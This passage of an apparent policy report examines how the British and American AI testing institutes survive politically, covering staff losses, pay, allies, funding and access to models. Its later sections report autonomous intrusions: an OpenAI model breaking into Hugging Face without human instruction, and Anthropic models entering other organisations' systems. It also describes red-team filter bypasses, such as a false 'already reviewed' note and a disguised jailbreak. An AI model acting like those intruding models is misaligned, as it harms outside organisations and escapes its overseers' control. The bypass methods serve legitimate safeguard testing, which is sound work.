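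According to an earlier version of the study, a change of party had raised the replacement rate by 28 percentage points for headteachers and 11 points for teachers a year after the election. Mayors appointed about 60% of headteachers politically, while two-thirds of teachers had passed an exam and had secure jobs. Scores fell by about a third as much as successful reforms, such as smaller classes, raise them.

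The best evidence that staffing was responsible is that neither staff turnover nor test scores changed at schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns. Spending does not explain the result, because towns with a new party in office briefly devoted a larger share of their budgets to education.

Not every change of party seems to cause this damage. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the Brazilian result and applied the same method to Chile, where he found no effect on test scores. Local rules about who can replace staff may explain the difference, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

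None of these studies looked at small technical teams. Bolton and colleagues found that an average of 4.4% of staff in the three highest ordinary grades left each year. At that rate, a team of 28 would lose about one person a year and could easily cope. But AI engineers have far better outside offers than most officials, and a small team can lose several people at once if they follow a respected leader who leaves. The Brazilian study is most relevant to teams whose members a new government can easily replace. Nearly everyone at the American institute was in that position in early 2025, when they were still on probation.

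Losses in 2025 also went well beyond anything in the American data. Piper, in *Expertise replaced*, written for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, reports that the number of career senior executives across the government fell by nearly 30%, even after counting any replacements. The worst case in the earlier study was a loss of 26% over three years, not counting replacements.

### The hiring drive of 2023 and its recruits

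President Biden's October 2023 order on AI started a hiring drive across the federal government. Agencies gained quicker ways to hire AI specialists, and existing fellowship schemes set aside places for them. By July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 recruits. The Department of Homeland Security planned to hire 50 more AI specialists for a corps modelled on the US Digital Service.

Many of these recruits had little job security because they were on probation or fixed terms. In February 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to dismiss probationary staff, and roughly 25,000 people across the government lost their jobs, although courts later ordered agencies to take some of them back. According to press reports that spring, many of the AI recruits had been dismissed or had quit. There seems to be no official count, so the share who stayed is unknown.

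In the model's terms, p had suddenly fallen. This affected future recruits as well as the people who left, because anyone considering a government job could now see how quickly it might end.

Ten months later the same administration began hiring technologists again. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, announced the US Tech Force, a program to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two years each at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. About 25 technology companies agreed to consider the recruits for jobs afterwards, and some of the companies' employees could take leave to serve as managers. Within weeks, the agency said that about 25,000 people had expressed interest.

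The government evidently had no trouble attracting applicants, even after the dismissals, but the programme's design assumes that the people it hires will leave. A team with steady turnover, made up entirely of people on two-year terms, loses half its members every year, and its average member has been there for one year. If newcomers need six months to become fully useful, a quarter of the team is still learning the job at any time.

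Engineers who would never take a permanent government job may agree to a fixed term of two years, and they bring up-to-date skills from industry. They have good reason to learn anything their next employer will value but much less reason to learn how a particular agency works, so permanent staff have to supply that knowledge.

### CISA's missing third

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services from attack. Between Trump's return to office and August 2026, nearly 1,000 of its employees, almost a third of its workforce, left or lost their jobs, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*.

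CISA's acting director planned to hire 300 people to fill the gaps. Even if the agency hires all 300, it will have replaced fewer than one in three of those who left. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more positions and cut more than $700 million. The homeland security secretary said the department had a plan to rebuild CISA over the next year, and members of Congress asked how these plans fit together.

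The headcount also leaves out differences in what people knew. One of those who left was David Stern, the driving force behind a scheme to warn organisations that ransomware criminals had broken into their networks, ideally before they locked any files. The scheme relies on tips from security researchers and companies. A new employee who takes over the list of contacts may still need years to earn the same trust from them.

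Industry leaders and local officials told a senator that CISA had become slower to respond and less helpful. In August, a group of Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to investigate. They wrote that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge. As members of the opposition, they had a reason to emphasise the damage, but Greig reports that CISA did not respond to questions about their letter.

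CISA's head is one of the officials responsible for the classified cyber tests of AI that Trump ordered in June 2026. The agency took on this work, one of the government's most demanding technical jobs, while it was short of nearly 1,000 people.

### What governments pay

The UK institute can't match the salaries at AI companies, but it pays its technical staff much more than ordinary civil servants earn. The table shows the pay scales in its 2025 job advertisements.

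| Level | Basic salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up more than half of the pay at the highest level. It lets the institute compete for specialists without rewriting civil service pay scales. But a government that lost interest could freeze or reduce the allowance without changing anyone's job or grade or getting Parliament's approval.

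The top rate is worth about $195,000, close to the limit of just under $200,000 for most American civil servants. H.R. 9363, the proposed law for the American centre, would let the centre pay up to 15 specialists nearly $300,000 each.

In 2025, leading AI companies advertised research engineering jobs in the United States with basic salaries starting at roughly $300,000. Employees can also receive shares worth far more than their salary. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, nearly eight times the UK institute's highest pay. The comparison is slightly unfair because salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco and the value of private company shares is uncertain. Still, doubling the institute's top allowance would raise total pay to only about $297,000, roughly where the companies' basic salaries started.

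Governments therefore have to attract people with something other than money. On its website, the AI Security Institute promises recruits priority access to top models, substantial computing resources and a structure that lets it work like a startup. It has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on these terms. Gailmard and Patty's model implies that governments should offer rewards like these, since they appeal mostly to people who care about the work.

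Government jobs can lose these attractions even if pay stays the same. If more developers withheld models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the institute's staff would have less information and less interesting work. A ban on publishing also makes the job less attractive to researchers, who build their reputations on published work. The American centre probably became a less attractive employer when it stopped reporting on leading American models.

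### How long people stay and where they go

Neither institute seems to publish figures on how long its technical staff stay. The number of technical staff at the UK institute roughly tripled between May 2024 and mid-2026, so even if nobody left, about two-thirds of them must have joined during that period. Its scientific leaders have been there longer, though, and many others had years of experience elsewhere.

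The best-known leavers have gone to industry, nonprofits, universities and other government jobs. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Conrad Stosz, who had worked on policy at the institute, went to Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for examining AI models. In Britain, Yarin Gal and David Krueger, two of the original taskforce's research directors, returned to university research. Ollie Ilott stayed in government and now leads its AI Taskforce. These are all senior people whose moves attracted attention, so their moves may be a poor guide to where ordinary engineers go.

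Some of these destinations are much better for the government than others. An official who moves to another department can still advise ministers and may know secrets that are useful there. A researcher who moves to a university can publish methods that the institute can use. Someone who joins a developer may help the company cooperate with testers, but the government can no longer direct that person's work and may be negotiating against them.

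### What remains when people leave

In the 2000s, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons needed to make more of a material code-named Fogbank for its W76 warheads. It had last made the material in the 1980s. GAO reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Relearning the process caused delays and added tens of millions of dollars to the cost.

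Better records would not have solved the whole problem. Engineers eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, and that modern cleaning methods removed the impurity. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded its role.

AI testing is easier to preserve, because much of the work exists as software. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, a free tool for building and running evaluations. To create a test, a user supplies three main parts:

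- a dataset of tasks, with the correct answers where they exist
- a "solver", which sets out how the model will attempt each task and which tools it can use
- a "scorer", which decides whether an attempt succeeded.

Inspect then runs the test, isolating the model's code if necessary, and records each step. Someone who joins the team after a test's designer has left can rerun the test or read the log to see where a model went wrong. The same test also works on models from different companies, which makes them easier to compare.

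Inspect would probably outlast the institute that made it. Its code is public, so no minister could withdraw it, and other organisations have good reason to maintain it. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, switched from its own software to Inspect, and the American centre uses it too. If the British institute closed, a new team could start with Inspect and save many months of programming.

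The tool helps much less with the judgement that testing needs. A user still has to choose tasks that matter, set a sensible token budget and notice when a result is misleading. For example, a log could show where Mythos Preview got stuck on the "Cooling Tower" range, but someone had to work out what the failure meant.

Written methods can pass on some of this judgement, especially when they record mistakes. A newcomer who follows the security procedures that the UK institute changed after its testing accident benefits from that lesson without repeating the accident. But guides go out of date, and they usually describe what worked. Often only a team's members remember the approaches they tried and abandoned.

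Old test results are valuable because nobody may be able to produce them later. Developers eventually withdraw older closed models, and a government that has not tested one by then may never get the chance. Old results remain useful for comparisons, such as the UK institute's comparison of open and closed models, only if someone knows how the staff ran the tests.

Hiring powers, pay allowances and procedures for security checks can also outlast the people who set them up. A successor could use them to fill an empty office quickly, since Britain built its first technical team in under a year. But the staff would still be new to government work, and experienced applicants might hesitate to join if they knew why the previous staff had left.

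Former staff are the closest substitute for experienced current staff, because they already have the experience. A government that stays on good terms with its former specialists could bring some of them back in an emergency, as Britain did with Henry de Zoete. This would be much faster than training new people.

This reserve of former staff shrinks quickly in AI. A tester who left in early 2024 would need to catch up before testing the models of late 2026. Former staff also have to be willing to return, and those who resigned from the US Digital Service in protest might not be.

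## What has protected the institutes besides law?

Software, old test results and former staff make a lost team easier to rebuild, but only if the government wants to rebuild it. Neither institute has a statute of its own, so each has depended since 2023 on politicians choosing not to close it. Some of their reasons may have had little to do with the quality of the institutes' work.

### Why governments build too little

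In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), Besley and Persson asked why many governments lack basic abilities such as collecting taxes and enforcing contracts. Part of their explanation is that a government pays for these abilities now, but its rivals may end up using them.

Their model has two groups that compete for power, and two periods. In the first period, the group in power decides how much to invest in the state. Who governs in the second period is random, and so is how badly the country needs something that benefits everyone, such as defence in a war. If the need is great enough, whichever group is in power spends the taxes on it. If not, that group taxes the other and gives the money to its own side. If the group that invested has lost power by then, its rivals can use the tax office it paid for to tax it.

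A version with invented numbers shows how this could apply to a team that tests AI. Suppose a government can set up the team now at a cost of 4, ready for use after the next election. With probability q, the country then faces an AI danger that threatens everyone, and the team is worth 10 to the government's supporters whoever is in office. Otherwise the team becomes a political tool. It is worth 10 to those supporters if their party is still in power, but does them 8 of harm if their rivals control it and use its findings to justify rules they oppose. If s is the chance of staying in power, the expected benefit is

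10q + (1 − q) × (10s − 8(1 − s)).

With a 0.2 chance of a shared danger (q) and a 0.5 chance of staying in power (s), the government expects a benefit of 2.8, so it does not build the team. It would build the team if s rose to 0.8, raising the benefit to 7.1, or if q rose to 0.6, raising it to 6.4. If q stayed at 0.2 and s fell to 0.3, the expected benefit would be just below zero, and the government would refuse the team even if it were free.

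Besley and Persson derived both effects in their fuller model. They also found that neither group invests in the ability to tax when each expects to lose power too often and no shared need is ever pressing enough to justify it.

Besley and Persson's evidence fits the model but does not prove it. In Britain, taxes rose from 16% to 20% of national income while one party, the Whigs, dominated Parliament between 1715 and 1759. Countries that had spent more years in foreign wars also tended to have stronger tax systems and more developed lending. Besley and Persson say that these are correlations, and some weaken in comparisons within regions.

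The model concerns tax offices and courts, so applying it to AI testers is a stretch. It also assumes that state capacity never wears out. AI tests can go out of date within a year, so a government has to decide again in every budget whether to invest. The fear of rivals is therefore more relevant to a testing team, because each new government can decline to renew what it inherits.

### Reputation, allies and adaptation

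*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) examines American agencies that got their way even when powerful politicians wanted something else. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Agriculture Department, persuaded Congress to put his bureau in charge of the national forests, although the Speaker of the House opposed it. Pinchot had convinced much of the press that nobody knew more about forestry than his bureau, which mailed out more than nine million circulars a year. Ranchers, women's clubs and conservationists also backed him.

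A year later Harvey Wiley, the department's chief chemist, won a national food and drug law with the support of more than 100 organisations. These organisations later defended his bureau whenever opponents tried to restrict it.

The Interior Department lost control of the forests in 1905 even though it had legal authority, plenty of money and beneficiaries in every state. Carpenter concluded that an agency gains room to act when it has a reputation, based on real skill, for doing something no other body can do, and when its supporters are too varied to belong to one party or interest group.

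*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) follows major American reforms after Congress passed them. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), a review of the book, gives the example of airline deregulation. The reform abolished the agency that had defended the old rules. The airlines that had gained most from those rules went bankrupt, and new ones invested in routes that suited the new system. Few people with influence then had a reason to restore the old rules. Other reforms remained law while later policies weakened them, which Patashnik calls "smothering".

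In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik cited research on new American programmes. In its first decade, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of changing substantially or ending, but the chance of outright termination is 1%. Congress is also more likely to repeal a law that passed with votes from one party than one that passed with votes from both.

Applied to the AI institutes, these accounts point to five possible protections:

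- companies that benefit from government testing or have come to rely on it
- supporters in more than one party, so that a change of government brings in fewer enemies
- a link to national defence, which every government needs
- alarming events, which make politicians expect to need the team
- partners abroad, who might stop cooperating with a country that closed its institute.

Testing any of them is difficult, because an institute that survived may never have been in much danger.

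### Companies that wanted a government tester

In 2024, technology companies and policy groups wrote to Congress three times in six months on behalf of the American institute or its parent, NIST. In April, more than 80 organisations asked for full funding of NIST's planned AI work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). In July, about 50 asked the Senate Commerce Committee to establish the institute in law. The Federation quoted one of their reasons, which was that a statute would let companies of all sizes keep a voice in writing standards.

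The broadest appeal came in October, when ITI and ARI (2024), a trade association and a campaign group, wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. The letter's 66 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, several universities and groups that campaign about catastrophic risks from AI. They warned that other countries might write the rules if the United States did not lead through its own institute.

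This coalition was varied for technology policy, but less so than Wiley's, which included farmers, doctors and women's clubs, with members all over the country. The 2024 signatories were mostly technology companies, researchers and policy groups, and few of them could threaten a politician's re-election.

The letters did not achieve their purpose. Congress did not pass a law on the institute that term, and the institute's budget stayed at $10 million or less. No one can show that company support saved the institute in early 2025, when it seemed likely to lose most of its staff. The best evidence that this support helped is that the Trump administration kept the voluntary agreements with developers and made the centre industry's main contact in government, while it dropped the work on discrimination and privacy. But an administration friendly to technology companies might have made the same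 choices without any letters.

OpenAI renewed the campaign on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on AI testing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for the centre to become a permanent institution with more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet member. Once the centre had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release.

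The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that the company's chief executive made the same distinction in person. Altman asked lawmakers for more testing money and more government scientists, but urged them to reject any requirement for federal approval.

Self-interest explains much of this. A well-funded tester without a veto could find dangerous flaws, reassure customers and give companies an argument against stricter rules, all at public expense. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal specified the override in far more detail than the testing bodies on which the rest of the proposal depended.

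Who does the testing also matters to companies. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers instead of models, argued that the way to keep testing from turning into licensing is to have a civilian agency do mostly unclassified tests (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

However, companies do not all want the same kind of institute. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic suggested a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. OpenAI expanded its requests in September, after the summer's security incidents, when it asked for mandatory national rules that included alignment evaluations before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

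By November, company support had not brought the centre more money or prevented the halt on publishing. A company can also support government testing in general while avoiding a particular test. Anthropic signed the October 2024 letter, but two years later it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute.

Patashnik's work suggests why this support has been fairly weak. Unlike the companies that rely on NIST's encryption standards, AI developers have made few investments that depend on either institute, so they could replace most of its services with private testers.

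OpenAI's proposal could bring the AI centre closer to the cryptographers' position. It would require developers to undergo regular assessments by outside firms that the centre had certified. Those firms would depend on the centre for their business, so they would have a strong reason to defend it.

### Supporters in both parties

Ted Budd was a useful ally for the centre because he belonged to the president's party. On 26 June 2026, the day after a House committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research. He argued that published findings help American researchers and companies, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's larger role and wanted the agency to work with the centre.

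The press release's title, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), was firmer than the letter, which asked for publication only "to the extent possible". That wording let officials decide that they could publish very little.

The centre published its two July reports on Chinese models within five weeks of Budd's letter. He may have helped, since he had praised such reports, but they also suited the administration. At most, his letter might have kept a partial halt from becoming a complete one.

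Senators from both parties followed with questions in August. Five Democrats asked how the administration judged the security risk of new models, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The next day, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked about oversight of unreleased models.

Banks sent his questions to the treasury secretary, who helps run the new classified tests. His letter shows that a politician can worry about dangerous AI without thinking the centre is the body that should deal with it.

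A week later, Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026), presented the centre's missing director and its silence on Chinese censorship as weaknesses in assessing Chinese AI. Budd and Khanna disagree about much else, but both defended the centre as an asset in the competition with China.

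OpenAI has also tried to keep the centre from looking like one party's project. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes the centre as created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump. "Strengthened" is a generous description, since the centre's budget has been flat.

Congress helped the centre most clearly by continuing to fund it. In January 2026 a Republican Congress allowed up to $10 million for the centre, which a Democratic administration had created. This is some evidence of support in both parties, though Congress also tends to repeat an old figure when nobody objects.

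Letters from members of Congress did not prevent the halt on publishing, the transfer of classified tests or the informal reporting to the White House. Officials can ignore a letter from one senator more easily than committees that can demand documents and summon witnesses, and Democrats will control those committees from January 2027.

Both main parties have supported the British institute while in office, but Labour had its own plans for regulation and so had little reason to see the institute as a rival party's tool.

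### Does national security keep an institute alive?

Besley and Persson's reasoning implies that a link to defence should protect a technical team, because each political party expects to need defence. Both institutes moved towards security in 2025. The American institute had just faced the threat of mass dismissals, and after the change it received more work instead.

The order of events weakens this explanation. The American institute already led a taskforce on national security in November 2024, yet its staff faced the threat of dismissal in February 2025. The institute then survived for more than three months before Lutnick announced its new mission. That mission therefore cannot have saved it in February, although officials may already have seen how useful its testers would be against China.

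The cybersecurity agency CISA is a strong counterexample. It has both a statute and an obvious security mission, yet Greig reports that it lost nearly a third of its workforce after Trump returned to office. Trump had fired its first director in 2020 for vouching for the security of that year's election, and Republicans later accused the agency of helping to censor conservatives. As in the two-period example, they saw CISA as a tool their rivals had used against them, and its work on power grids and hospitals did not outweigh that.

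National security is also a doubtful explanation for the British institute's survival. Labour had kept the institute for seven months before changing its name, and it was already growing. The new emphasis on crime and defence may have helped it win funding later, and probably made it easier to work with the Trump administration.

The security mission also had a serious drawback for the American centre. Carpenter found that an agency is vulnerable if politicians can easily get the same service elsewhere. The centre had few competitors in government for discrimination testing, but cyberattacks are the NSA's speciality, and the NSA has secret intelligence and far more money. Once politicians saw AI testing as a security matter, they had an obvious alternative to a small team in a standards agency. The June 2026 order gave the classified cyber tests to other agencies, much as Congress had once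 moved the forests to a bureau it trusted more.

Security was also officials' reason for the halt on publishing. The security mission helped the centre look essential to the administration, but it also made the centre's work less visible to everyone else.

### Mythos and the escaped agents

Alarming events should lead governments to spend more on testing, since the investment is more worthwhile when they expect to need it more. But Besley and Persson also found that when the present need is urgent, money is scarce, and a government invests less in what it will need later.

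The American response to Mythos Preview looks partly like this. The White House turned to agencies that already had secure computers and intelligence staff, which was quicker than building up the centre.

The centre's budget is weaker evidence of the effect of Mythos than it seems. Congress had agreed the current figure three months before Anthropic announced the model. The next regular chance to change it was the funding bill for the fiscal year that began on 1 October. The Senate's version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November.

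Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion of regular spending. Even the $100 million that Obernolte briefly proposed for the centre would be about 0.12% of that.

The incidents of summer 2026 were more alarming than a test result because they affected real organisations. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without any human instruction. Identifying the model as responsible took several days, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into other organisations' systems.

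*Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that members of both parties called for legislation in September. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but ABC News found in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Neither the calls for legislation nor the pact had yet brought the centre more money.

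The British government promised its institute the extra £120 million in October, six months after Mythos and about two months after the incidents. The original £100 million came five months after the release of ChatGPT, so this was the second time a large sum followed a public shock.

Two cases are too few to prove the connection. Burnham had already promised to make AI a priority, so he might have increased the budget anyway. The institute had also been growing since well before the summer's incidents. It is safer to conclude that events helped the government justify paying for a stronger institute it already wanted.

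The contrast with Washington also reflects how each country approves spending. British ministers with a majority can promise money within weeks and expect Parliament to approve it. An American administration needs Congress to fund a larger centre, and this administration does not seem to have asked it to.

Funding prompted by an alarm may not last. Patashnik notes that it is hard to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, because few people can see how they have benefited. AI testers have the same difficulty. If they help a developer fix a flaw before criminals find it, the public sees nothing happen and its memory of the last incident fades.

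### What partners abroad can protect

In Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed to create an international network of the institutes. Members first met in San Francisco that November, with the American institute as chair. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The original name included "AI Safety Institutes", but by then both the American and British members had dropped "safety" from their names.

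The network has not visibly prevented any cut or closure. It also did not stop the Trump administration from removing cooperation with allies from the centre's list of tasks and adding resistance to foreign regulation. The United States has nevertheless remained a member. Membership requires little and gives American officials a say in how other countries test AI. This fits the centre's current task of keeping American influence over international standards, so the United States has a reason to stay even without loyalty to its partners.

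If a member left the network, the effect on the others would depend on which member it was. In early 2025, members jointly tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean. Without Kenya, the group would have found it harder to judge answers in Kiswahili. If the United States left, the others would lose a partner with close ties to most leading developers, though the British institute deals with several of them directly. If Britain left, the network would need a new coordinator, but anyone could still use the British testing software.

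The two largest institutes can also work together without the network. Britain and the United States signed their own agreement on AI testing in April 2024, and they jointly assessed Kimi K3. A small institute gains much more from shared methods than it could produce alone. The network therefore probably protects the British and American teams least and small members most, because ministers in those smaller countries can see that closing their institute would cut them off from larger ones.

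Members would find it harder to leave the network if they relied on it for something they could not easily replace. OpenAI has suggested that the network could eventually help governments check whether others are applying agreed safeguards. Altman has separately proposed an American-led forum that would give participating countries access to the technology if they followed its rules. A government in such a forum would need people who could understand those rules and show that it was following them, so it would have a practical reason to keep its testers even if its ministers had lost interest in AI safety.

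## Is an institute that survives still useful without independence or power?

A government can keep its AI testers for years and still get little from them. Neither the British institute nor the American centre can make a company hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. Both also depend on politicians who may dislike the test results and on companies that may stop cooperating. The tests have done more good than these limits suggest, but the public has learned much less from them than it could have, especially in the United States.

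### What developers share with the testers

The American centre has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The centre has renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers let government staff test models before and after release, and frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the taskforce the institute set up in November 2024, and the agreements allow tests on classified computers.

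By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but had published only a handful of reports. Most of what the staff learned had therefore stayed with developers and other officials, even before the administration halted reports on leading American models in June. The full agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may also delay or veto a report.

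The British arrangements are not much easier to inspect. In 2024 a committee of MPs asked the institute to disclose which models it had tested before release, what it had found and whether it had requested changes, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The institute has since published detailed reports on many models, but there still seems to be no complete public list of those it has tested. MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind in October 2026 about how they work with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

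### Tests that changed a product

Testers without legal powers have persuaded developers to change their products. OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT Agent are one example. Anthropic described another in September 2025, after giving both institutes early versions of the filters that block requests for help with weapons. The testers found that material could get past a filter if it carried a false note saying a human had already reviewed it. They also built a jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just fixing that one flaw.

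Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. By the end of 2025 its staff had broken the safeguards of every system they had tested, though this was getting harder. They needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The developers' own work probably explains much of the improvement in safeguards.

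All of these were changes to safeguards, which are a small burden for a developer compared with losing a launch. No company seems to have publicly cancelled a release because of either institute's findings. Voluntary cooperation would face a much harder test if testers found a danger that nobody could fix quickly, because the company would have to choose between its revenue and their advice.

### When access failed

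Access to models has never been fully reliable. In 2024, developers were slow to give the British institute early access, which worried MPs, according to Computer Weekly. In September 2026, the institute missed several important models.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing. Then, on 22 September, it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, by ITPro's Ross Kelly (2026), cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it, saying "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

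The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an 11 October report that American developers could again give the institute early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

The reversal came too late for the institute to test the September models before release, since they had gone on sale before the dispute became public. Its staff could still test the public versions, but only with the safeguards on, and after millions of people might already have started using the models.

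### Would legal powers have helped?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a legal right to test models and of a power to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee praised the institute but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access or disclosure of incidents. Such cooperation also doesn't ensure that anyone acts when the government's testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

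Others had made similar proposals, though they disagree about who should hold the powers. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reported a call in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make the institute itself the regulator. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the Labour government had a milder plan to give the institute a statutory basis in order to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

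Developers might stay somewhat open with the institute if it were kept separate from a regulator. But they would know that a worrying result could still reach the regulator unless the law forbade the institute to pass it on, and such a ban would defeat much of the purpose of testing.

Ministers have moved partway towards compulsory access. In October they tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

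Using such a power against a foreign company could be difficult. The committee noted that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. In September, a British order to hand over GPT-6 Sol would have conflicted with the White House's request. Britain could threaten to shut a company out of its market, but the company might decide that angering Washington would hurt it more. A legal right to test would help most when a developer simply prefers not to cooperate. It is unclear whether that happened with Mythos 5.1 or whether the American policy applied there too.

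The American government has considerable influence over AI model releases, even without a specific law. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reported in July that the White House had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official, however, told CNBC that the administration does not give approval for private companies' releases.

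The American centre could therefore affect a release without a veto, provided its findings reach the officials who make these requests. This weakens the complaint that the centre is powerless. It is less reassuring to companies and the public, because informal pressure has no published criteria and no obvious way to appeal. Britain has much less informal influence over American developers.

### Closeness to the president

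Critics fear that the centre's informal reporting to the White House will lead officials to tone down its findings. This reporting could also make the findings more influential, because an official who can join the meetings where decisions are made may achieve more than one whose report stays within the Commerce Department.

By November the closer relationship had not brought the centre a larger budget, and it was not obvious that the centre had to give up its public voice to maintain it. The British institute moved to the department that serves the prime minister in 2026 and kept publishing, which suggests that an institute can be close to the head of government and still be open. But Burnham wanted stronger oversight of AI, so the institute's findings have mostly helped him, and a prime minister who found them inconvenient would be a better test of whether it can stay open.

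There is no public evidence that American officials have altered the centre's measurements. But they could mislead people without altering any, by choosing which reports to publish. Suppose a centre tests 100 models and finds serious problems in 20. Officials release 72 of the 80 clean reports but only four of the other 20. Every published report is accurate, but only about 5% of them describe a serious problem, compared with 20% of all the reports.

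Two-thirds of the 24 unpublished reports in this example describe a serious problem. If readers knew which models the centre had tested, they could treat a missing report as a warning. This is a good reason to publish a list of tested models even when the results must stay secret, as British MPs asked their own institute to do in 2024.

Publication matters more for testers who lack other powers. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash new cars and publish the results. Buyers can avoid cars with poor crash ratings, so manufacturers have a reason to improve even where no rule requires it. When the administration halted reports on leading American models, it took away the centre's main way of influencing developers through their customers.

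### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Some tests do have to be secret. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester needs to know the right answer, which governments classify. In 2025, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share, and Anthropic used it to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. A private tester could not have drawn up that list with the same authority.

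Cyberattacks raise a similar problem. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, strongly criticizes the classified tests that Trump ordered in June, but accepts that classifying a benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. Testers with access to classified information can also compare a model's attacks with what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers' methods, to judge whether the model would give a hostile state anything new.

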